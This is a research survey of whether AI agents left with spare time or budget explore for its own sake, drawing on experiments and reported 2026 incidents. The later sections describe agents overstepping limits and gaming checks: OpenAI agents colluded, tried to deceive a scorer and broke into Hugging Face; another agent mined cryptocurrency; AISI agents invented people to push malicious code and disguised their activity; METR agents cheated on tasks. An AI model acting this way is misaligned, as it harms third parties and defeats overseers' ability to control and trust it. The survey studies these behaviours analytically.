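Older experiments suggest the opposite. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Good players try every option enough times to find the best. The models often settled on one option early and never went back to the best one. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results instead of the raw list.

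In 2025 Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson tested language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than human players did. The exception was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which did better than people.

A player with a strong taste for novelty would keep returning to neglected options, so the bandit results are evidence against such a taste in those models. The results count for less today because all of these models are old, and o1's success suggests that longer reasoning removed much of the weakness. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics in tests before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model probably couldn't do that without searching well beyond the first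 promising idea.

But people gave Fable 5.2 those problems, so the results show that it can explore when a task calls for it, not that it would do so for its own sake. A bandit is also a poor place to look for the preferences in Anthropic's tests, because pressing a neglected button produces only another number. A model could love designing imaginary ecosystems and have no interest in seeing that number.

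### From choosing a task to leaving one

The model gives up nothing by choosing the more interesting of two tasks, because both are allowed, neither is half finished, and it has to do one of them. Even a very slight preference would be enough to settle every such choice. Elo ratings measure how consistently a model picks one task over another, not how much it would give up to do that task.

To leave an easy task unasked, an agent has to notice an alternative that nobody offered and abandon or delay something it was told to do. Its training in following instructions discourages this. A model's conduct can also differ greatly from its stated preferences. Mythos Preview was the model most drawn to difficult tasks in the tests, but some copies reportedly gave up on tasks in use because they were difficult.

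An agent that has already delivered its work is closer to the test's conditions, since it no longer has to give up anything to do what it prefers. But it can also stop, and Anthropic's question didn't offer that option, so we can't tell from the ratings whether Mythos 5.1 would rather invent a language or do nothing.

To measure how its models weigh one thing against another, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between changes to its own circumstances that the model had suggested and small benefits to other people. Under the default wording, the model chose the change 83% of the time when the alternative was saving a user a few hours, but only 12% of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as an insult. The same method would show whether a model chooses a more interesting task over saving a user's time, but only by asking the model, not by observing what it does.

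An experiment could connect the answers to unprompted behaviour as follows:

1. Ask a model to choose between many pairs of jobs, including dull ones such as repairing dates, and record how often it picks each.
2. In fresh runs, assign one of the dull jobs in a harness that keeps running after delivery. Leave a second job where the agent will come across it, for instance in the project's list of open issues. The instructions allow the agent to take it up or to stop, but never suggest doing either.
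3. In half of the runs, make the second job one that the model usually picks. In the other half, make it one that the model usually rejects but that is just as useful and takes as long.
4. Record whether the agent starts the second job, whether it does so before delivering the first, and how much time it spends on it.

If the agent takes up the preferred job much more often, its stated preference carries over to what it does unasked. If it takes up both about equally often, it is probably just looking for ways to help. If it ignores both, the preference may exist only in its answers. The most worrying result would be the agent starting the preferred job before delivering its assigned work, because the preference would then affect the assigned work as well as the agent's spare time. The experimenter could then make late delivery increasingly harmful to the user and see when the agent stops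 interrupting its assigned work.

About 140 runs in each group would be enough to give the experiment the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 15% rate of taking up the second job. It would be harder to make that job look like an ordinary part of the project, and a model that recognised it as bait might leave it alone for that reason. It would also help to include a Claude model with little preference for inventive work. If that model took up the inventive job as often as Mythos 5.1 did, the preference tests would be a poor guide to which agents stray from their assigned work.

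## What language-model agents do when given no task

Several research groups have given agents tools and time but no task. Some agents designed algorithms or invented sports, while others reread the same few files until their time ran out. The experiments used different models, tools and prompt wording, which explains at least part of the variation in results.

### A notebook and an operator

In 2025 Szeider tested six models: GPT-5, o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each agent could keep notes and send messages to a human operator, but couldn't open files or run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent began each cycle with the note it had written at the end of the previous one. Szeider told each agent "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also described it as designed for continuous exploration, so the prompt wasn't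 entirely neutral about what to do.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent worked on algorithms that imitate ants' scent trails and added a "negative pheromone" to mark routes worth avoiding. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it had no means of running, and found four bugs by reading the code. In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, recorded the prediction as false, and decided to predict broader categories of action in future. In the remaining seven runs, agents theorised about their own nature.

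| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six models received the same label in all three runs. Shuffling the 18 labels at random would give any one model about a 9% chance of this. Part of the consistency may come from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. Szeider kept it at 0.2 or below, so repeated runs of one model would tend to be similar anyway.

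The operator may also have influenced the results. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini averaged between five and eight messages to the operator per run. The other three models averaged fewer than three, and all seven projects came from those three models. The operator's replies may have encouraged agents to look inward, or models that tend to look inward may also tend to write to the operator more.

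No agent asked for more capabilities, although they could have asked an operator. This is some evidence against a drive for control in these models.

### Folders full of unfinished work

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put agents in an environment more like the database agent's. They built four folders of invented public-service records, covering a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each contained unresolved problems, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data, and the researchers could check solutions against the records. An agent could list, read and write files, create directories, run restricted Python code, or finish. Only the agent could change the folder's contents.

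Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." A fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Each of ten models worked in each folder 15 times under each prompt, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

Across all runs, including those with the summary task, agents spent 84.1% of their turns exploring. Given an open-ended prompt, they looked at the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or chose a task of their own in only 18.7%. Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3% of the open-ended runs as idle, meaning the agent reached its turn or time limit without writing a file, though most of these agents were reading. When the prompt asked for a summary, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs, although half of the agents never opened the records they were summarising.

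This exploration doesn't look much like curiosity. Agents spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files they had already read, and only 7.9% opening a record for the first time. Each folder held nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so an agent that preferred new material could have read everything in about a dozen turns and then finished or tried something else. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly this in one run, reading each file once and finishing at turn nine. Under the same prompt, Mistral Small was still rereading the introductory file at turn 50.

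Some agents may have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed instructions but had no tool for asking for them. A deployed agent could have sent a message, and its log would have looked quite different.

The researchers later tried a prompt closer to what a busy manager might write: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine models that took part in both sets of runs behaved much as before. They named at least one of the unresolved problems in 59% of runs and worked on a problem in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs. In 35% of its runs, it left a file that contradicted the records.

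That difference is a reason to treat the averages with caution. Most of the panel's models are small or older, and four of the ten have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Producing something often wasn't always a good sign. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in more than half of them it wrote only boilerplate. In a typical run, Llama 3.1 8B listed directories for 36 of its 50 turns, created four empty ones, and wrote the same generic file three times.

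Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw similar habits in another small model, Qwen3-4B, which they told to be curious and to set its own tasks. It chose common programming exercises, including a calculator, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. When the prompt encouraged it to explore its files, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. The paper does not report how often these patterns occurred.

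### Testing the limits of an empty folder

Kozachek and Srivastava also compared their runs with 1,000 earlier ones, in which the same models had the same prompts but almost nothing to read. Agents produced something in 18.7% of runs with real content and 16.0% without it, which is not a clear difference, but boundary probing was lower with content, at 0.34 turns per run compared with 0.87. Agents with content spent only about four more turns per run rereading, so the drop in probing was not simply due to having fewer turns left for it.

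Novelty is probably not why these agents probed more in an almost empty folder. An agent driven by visit counts would do the same, but these agents readily reread old files. Such a folder may leave a model with little to comment on except its own restrictions. In the full folders, most of the probing was reasoning about Python modules that the sandbox had blocked, with few attempts to get out.

The size of the drop also depends on the exact wording of the prompts. In a small follow-up in the empty folder, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced one model's probing from about three turns per run to almost none.

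### Thirty hours on an island

Agents did far more in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 simulated bodies on an island with high platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents saw the island as text and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. They could also write programs and keep notes. Every hour for 30 hours, the harness cleared each agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's notes and programs.

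The agents built towers, spelled out their name in cubes, and set up bowling and basketball. One arranged eight cubes around a monument and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, worked out that the catches had come too quickly to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Agents starting from identical conditions also developed different habits. Agent 12 drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier drawings to avoid repeating a shape.

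Some of the agents' activity amounted to experiments. The island's highest point, the Spire, was too high to hit with a throw from the ground. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the jump's speed and flies much higher. The researchers hadn't known this was possible, because another AI model had added the rule while writing the island's code. One agent tested the idea by throwing a block while falling, and the block rose less than usual, which is consistent with the rule.

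Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents that had no notes from the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, and the newcomers averaged 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

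The model hadn't changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's files, the time it needed to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. False notes did lasting harm. Agent 12 had recorded that jumping was useless for climbing and never got onto a platform in 30 hours. Agent 7 believed it had to build towers by throwing blocks, and it built taller ones after the researchers erased that belief.

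A file in each agent's workspace told it that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring, so the agents may have been following instructions rather than a drive of their own. But five more Opus 4.7 agents, without this file and with a much shorter prompt, took up a similar range of activities. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the file but did much less, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The description was therefore not necessary for Opus 4.7 to be active or enough to make the other models as active, although those models also ran in different harnesses.

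The harness, however, discouraged inactivity. The model often ended its turn as though it was done, and each time it received the reply "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even the agents with the shorter prompt got this message. In an ordinary harness, many of these runs might have ended early, before any bowling appeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what Opus 4.7 does when it has to continue, but weaker evidence that it would choose to continue.

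The agents may also have been imitating people when they chose their activities. Bowling, basketball and giant drawings are what a person might do in a building game, and the model has probably read many accounts of such games. But imitation can't explain how the agents learned the island's rules, because the island didn't exist when the model was trained.

### Conversations that go in circles

Language models given only their own output tend to repeat themselves. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no topic or goal. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and shorter conversations with other models.

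The models kept producing new words but few new ideas. Kong and colleagues represented the meaning of each ten-round stretch as a list of numbers, then measured its distance from the opening stretch. A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 1 means the stretches are unrelated in meaning. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.192.

This figure alone doesn't prove repetition, because a conversation could stay close to its opening topic and still cover many different ideas. The range of meanings within a stretch of conversation also shrank over time, though only slightly. Reddit discussions of matched topics and length moved 0.140 further from their openings than the models' conversations did. But people on Reddit bring in news and experiences from outside the thread, while the models had only one another's text. The difference may therefore reflect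 the closed conversations as much as the language models.

None of the 13 remedies tested reliably helped, including giving the models different personas, removing their memory, mixing model families and inserting random material every 30 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary 36 times larger, but its output's distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse mostly taught it to repeat nonsense. A single model talking to itself levelled off in much the same way, so models' tendency to agree with each other isn't the only cause.

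Kong and colleagues favour feedback as the explanation. Whatever a model writes becomes part of its next input, which makes common patterns more likely to recur. In Llama 3 8B, they found that components which look up and copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

Where a conversation ends up depends on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of identical models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model's final responses clustered in their own region, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, meaning states a system settles into from many starting points. The clusters also appeared when the models discussed the topics without taking sides. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in over 90% of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself, the two copies moved from philosophy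 to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. Opus 4's successor, Opus 4.1, theorised about itself in all three of Szeider's runs.

Models tend to write about particular subjects even without a conversation partner. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models given minimal, topic-neutral inputs. More than half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics, while Llama's most frequent subject was literature. An agent that starts a coding project when left alone may therefore be doing what its training made most familiar rather than seeking novelty.

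### Kellogg's "boredom" runs

Tim Kellogg and Strix, an AI agent Kellogg built on Claude, informally tested what they call boredom. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, Strix describes prompting GPT-4o mini with "Follow your curiosity. There's no wrong answer." and letting it run for 30 iterations. The model kept listing things it could explore without exploring any of them, and 47% of its output counted as collapsed into repetition. Giving it an identity, with values and a purpose, reduced this to 34%.

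That improvement is doubtful. In a further test, Strix compared 651 lines of memories from a real agent with a four-line invented persona. The collapse rate was between 47% and 49% with either, no better than in the original run with no identity. The identities did affect what the model repeated itself about.

Strix also argues that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, resist repetition better than conventional models. One such model, Qwen3-Next, scored 0.24 for similarity between successive outputs, while a conventional 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 and got stuck converting hours to minutes. But the two models differ in training as well as architecture, so it's unclear which caused the difference. In a later summary in *Strix Research*, Strix puts more weight on the model family and reports that some models collapse every time and others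 never do.

The measure only compares words, so it would not detect a model that kept making the same point in different words. "Boredom" is also a misleading name for the result, since these models stayed with what was familiar.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the agent could affect | Length | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Its own notes and a human operator | 10 cycles | Projects or self-study, depending on the model |
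| Kozachek and Srivastava | Files in a folder | Up to 50 turns | Rereading, with nothing written |
| Nachkov and colleagues | Files and code | Repeated runs | Stock programming exercises |
| Cloos and colleagues | Objects on an island | 30 hours | Games, buildings and experiments with Opus 4.7 |
| Kong and colleagues | Only the conversation | 200 to 1,000 rounds | New words with little new meaning |
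| Strix | Only its own text | 30 iterations | Repetition, depending on the model |

Stronger models seem to do more when given no task. When Cloos and colleagues had a language model score agents for playful behaviour on the island, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. But capability can't be the only factor, since GPT-5.5 is also a strong model and spent much of its time resting or tidying its notes. Kong and colleagues found no sign that more capable models repeated themselves less in closed conversations. Some Claude models favour inventive tasks in preference tests, which may partly explain the differences between models.

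The surroundings matter too, although adding more material isn't enough. Agents produced about as little in the public-service folders, which had plenty to read, as in an empty one. On the island, a thrown rock could break into new blocks that an agent hadn't expected, which gave it something to investigate. Files in a static folder don't change, however often an agent reads them. Agents may need a world that responds to what they do, but the two experiments also used different models. Running Opus 4.7 in the folders and GPT-4.1 mini on the island would help separate the two explanations.

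A record of past activity can help an agent avoid repeating itself. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent kept choosing the same task when it failed to record having done it. Agent 12 used its list of drawings to avoid that mistake. But too much remembered text can also make a model repetitive. In early trials on the island, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though the harness summarised their long histories. Clearing the context every hour helped. The best way to keep an agent busy may be to give it a short written record of what it has done instead of the full text.

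Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on weaker models. Kozachek and Srivastava found that, in the education folder, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompts, 0% with one rewording of "Do what you want." and 100% with another. The broad patterns were more stable. Qwen still wrote little, and Llama still wrote boilerplate.

A harness can also include instructions not to fill idle time. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents operating on the open internet, whose original instructions included "You have no independent goals" and left them silent when idle. The agents became more active after the researchers removed those instructions, but they didn't sustain the activity on their own. Other things were changing at the time, so removing the instructions may not have been the only cause.

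### Permission to do anything

An agent told "Do what you want" has permission to go bowling and breaks no rule by doing so, just as the people who gave themselves electric shocks were free to press the button. These experiments show what agents pursue when they are allowed to, but don't test whether they would break a rule to pursue it. The agents also start with no task, whereas the database agent has finished a job and has instructions that may still apply.

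The island could provide a better test. Eight of the 13 Opus 4.7 agents climbed the Spire when nothing forbade it. Suppose the researchers told new agents that they could do anything except climb it, and told others to stay off a low, dull platform. If agents broke the Spire rule much more often than the platform rule, the Spire's appeal would be a likely reason. If they obeyed both rules, their interest in the Spire would look like a preference among permitted activities. Agents might treat the rule as part of a game, so the researchers would need to make clear that it was serious.

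*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a situation closer to ordinary spare time. Its agent starts choosing its own work when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In the session the paper presents, the agent could inspect the system, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but a policy ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. This single demonstration, in which the agent chose its work from built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement, provides little evidence of what an agent would do if the policy forbade something interesting.

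In early trials of the island experiment, before Cloos and colleagues had isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined their world. Some found other copies of the experiment running in parallel and interacted with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers give no counts. The prompt they later published included an instruction to work only inside the agent's own directory, but it is unclear whether these early agents had that instruction. Their activity was unsanctioned if they did, but otherwise they were exploring as invited, in places the researchers hadn't thought to close off. The researchers then put each agent in a sandbox, so the 13 main runs can't show whether Opus 4.7 would have stayed on the island without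 one.

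## Agents with budget left that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked another company. Investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, so this incident gives better evidence about motive than most. In this and similar cases, it helps to ask whether the agents had spare capacity and why, and what aim they stated. The next question is which cause fits best: a drive for novelty, pursuit of the task beyond its limits, a learned habit, or a misread instruction or request from another agent.

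### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity exercises. Each required an agent to break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw, and the instructions ruled out any other route. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets that lasted for days. Wijk and colleagues investigated the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They reported that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

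Many of the exercises had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the target programs impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

One agent with such an exercise concluded that the exercise's flaw could never produce the answer. It had noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used to install software, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted to this improvised message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

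The agents soon found a general way to get the answers to their exercises without solving them. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed a scorer would check the transcripts of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because the agents hoped to find material there that showed how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

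Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents feared, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Many of them were therefore in much the same position as Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has made its million paperclips but can't be sure that they count. Such an agent has a reason to use its whole budget even if it has no interest in anything new.

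### The reasons the agents gave

Some of the agents' reasoning sounds like curiosity. On finding the board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But the excitement often came with a practical plan. Another agent, just as excited, immediately considered asking the others for help, since they might already have solved its problem.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

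| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The 44 agents labelled with opportunistic exploration are the best statistical evidence for curiosity in this incident. But the labelling was generous, averaging almost four motives per agent, and agents may also explore to find something that would help their score. When the language model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. All other motives, including exploration, made up the remaining 10% or so.

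A few remarks are harder to explain by the score alone. One agent decided to do some work for its intellectual value, adding that it might help a peer. Another reasoned that its large budget left room for exploratory research. A third, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, hoped that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration" and also mentioned its large budget. In the last two cases, spare budget seems to have made the agent more willing to do things with no clear benefit for its own exercise. However, these are isolated remarks from more than a thousand very long transcripts, and all three agents were also considering other agents' interests.

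Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. A novelty drive would produce that pattern, but so would a search for a solution after the obvious routes had failed. The two explanations differ in what should happen once a place turns out to be useless for the task. One of the main organisers of the cheating research sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets. They found none, and the organiser seemed to lose interest in the attack, although other agents were still working their way into new systems. That suggests it cared about the exercise more than about exploring. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

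Many agents also risked their own exercises to get information for the others. One still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to end its run early for an experiment. It hesitated, then agreed because it thought its chance of passing was already close to zero. An agent with a strong novelty drive should have been reluctant to agree, since it would encounter nothing new after its run ended.

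This willingness to help may have come from training. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the research model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, which would make other agents part of the cause.

Misreading the instructions is a much weaker explanation, because agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One continued anyway, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

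### Harder tasks, longer runs and a trained habit

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a clearer picture of how much the impossible exercises mattered. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An exercise that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. (The 22% is lower than the developers' estimate of impossible exercises, possibly because OpenAI's set-up accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it.)

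This is good evidence that blocked tasks lead to unsanctioned activity, but weaker evidence against curiosity as a cause. An agent's run ends when it solves its exercise and submits the answer, so even a very curious agent has no spare time to find a message board. To compare the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to let some successful agents keep running.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. This could happen even if they didn't grow restless. If every agent had a constant 1% chance of joining each hour, about 8% would have joined after eight hours and 52% after three days. Hard exercises also take longer, so the effects of difficulty and running time are hard to separate.

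The habit of probing the environment seems to have developed during training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that it had far more access than its designers had intended, used that access to change the time, and earned the reward. OpenAI reviewed past reasoning and found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

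Like other training that rewards persistence, this training can produce behavior that looks like curiosity. The agent might keep probing even where it has nothing to gain, since a habit can outlast the conditions that produced it. But OpenAI's evidence is mostly about agents whose tools were missing or broken, so it doesn't show whether an agent with an easy job would behave the same way.

In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which of them mattered. But it suggests that the behaviour depended on the setting and was not a fixed drive.

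The explanation that best fits the incident is that the agents pursued the task beyond its limits, and that their trained persistence and their adoption of one another's goals made this worse.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes, some of which they did not catch for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They had no time to check the motive labels in detail. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

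For studying curiosity, how the transcripts were selected is a bigger problem than how well they were read. OpenAI supplied transcripts of agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the attack, so the transcripts contain almost nothing about how the tens of thousands of other agents used their time, including any that explored harmlessly. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't give it a solvable exercise and see whether it still looked for other agents. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

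### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other agent tasks. During training, the agent probed the internal network and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. ROME's developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty configuration, but the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

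None of the assigned tasks included or required mining, so it was both off-task and unsanctioned. It is less clear whether the mining used spare capacity. The agent's exercises may not have needed those processors, but the mining took computing power from the training run, so from the developers' point of view the capacity was already in use.

The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining was a means to some other goal, but they don't identify the goal. Their account includes none of the agent's reasoning and doesn't show whether the agent had finished its exercise, got stuck or was still making progress.

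A novelty drive does not explain the mining well, because mining repeats the same kind of calculation and soon offers nothing to learn. A drive for control fits better. Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment to money in a bank account, and cryptocurrency is money, but nothing in the published description shows that the agent could have spent it. The agent may also have been imitating people who break into servers, since they often use them to mine cryptocurrency. If a model's training data covers computer security extensively, it probably includes many descriptions of this. Little has been published about the circumstances, so the cause remains unknown. An open-ended motive is harder to rule out here than in the Hugging Face incident, but mainly because there is much less evidence.

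### Breaking the rules when the task was possible

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, and impossible tasks can't explain all of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

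The challenge was hard, and AISI had set up some of the prompts incorrectly, which led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs, an agent went beyond that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Unlike the database agent, the agents at AISI had not finished their work. A task can be possible but difficult, and an illicit route may look easier or more likely to succeed. AISI concludes that the agents did this to complete the challenge, and its account gives no sign of a separate interest in the people or projects they targeted.

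AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave real people alone. Some of the agents may have misjudged what AISI allowed. In the worst case, that seems unlikely, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. But AISI can't yet tell to what extent this agent believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the puzzle, a learned habit of treating its surroundings as a game could partly explain its behavior.

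Outside experts disagreed about how much blame for the incident belongs to the people who set up the test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people asked a system to hack and it did, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures those people's decisions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried that agents repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Both experts attribute the behaviour to the task.

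### Nine days of conversation

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had plenty of spare time but rarely started anything of their own. The study ran six agents around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with email, a chat server and unrestricted use of a command line. By default, OpenClaw prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention, which should have given it 48 chances a day to act on its own initiative. Instead, the agents usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

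Faults in the harness may explain some of this, because scheduled prompts often failed to arrive. But after the researchers fixed the set-up, they still saw no self-directed projects except when a person explicitly asked for them. The standard prompt also told agents to report that all was well if nothing needed attention, which made it easy for them to stop.

Two of the same agents, Ash and Flux, exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens after a researcher who did not own them told them to answer each other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. During the exchange they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background process to check for new messages indefinitely.

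Nobody had asked for a protocol, and Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can use resources on unintended goals. Of these cases, this one comes closest to open-ended motivation. But the request had no end point, because every reply had to contain a new question. When the researcher instead asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. Token use was also low, averaging about 280 tokens an hour, or a couple of paragraphs.

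Most of what the two agents did came from following an open-ended request. The security problem was that they accepted it from someone with no authority to spend their owner's resources.

### Cheating on METR's hardest tasks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed whether agents inside AI companies could begin operating without permission. METR wrote that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*). A companion to the report, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, counts more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating, excluding failed attempts.

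Like the agents on ExploitGym, an agent that can't solve a task has time left in its budget but no productive, permitted way to use it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also covers AI risk, attributes the cheating to training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. Such training would encourage cheating on hard tasks, but would do much less to encourage unusual behaviour after easy ones.

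### The cases side by side

| Case | Capacity left over | Why it was left over | Apparent aim | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Up to several days of budget | Many impossible exercises, and doubt about the scoring | Passing the scorer and helping peers | Pursuit of the task beyond its limits, reinforced by other agents |
| ROME | Processors its exercises may not have needed | Unknown | Unknown, with no reasoning published | Unknown |
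| AISI | Running time and open internet access | A hard challenge, with misleading prompts in some runs | Solving the challenge | Pursuit of the task beyond its limits |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Round-the-clock running time | Waiting for instructions | Keeping the conversation going, as asked | An open-ended request from someone without authority |
| METR's hardest tasks | Budget with no productive permitted use | Tasks too hard for the agents | Appearing to succeed | Pursuit of the task beyond its limits |

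Three of the five cases involve tasks that were too hard or blocked. Curiosity is not the best-supported cause of any of them, although ROME's motive is unknown. No row describes an agent that finished an easy job with most of its budget left and then broke a rule. The database agent would be doing that if it opened the payroll tables.

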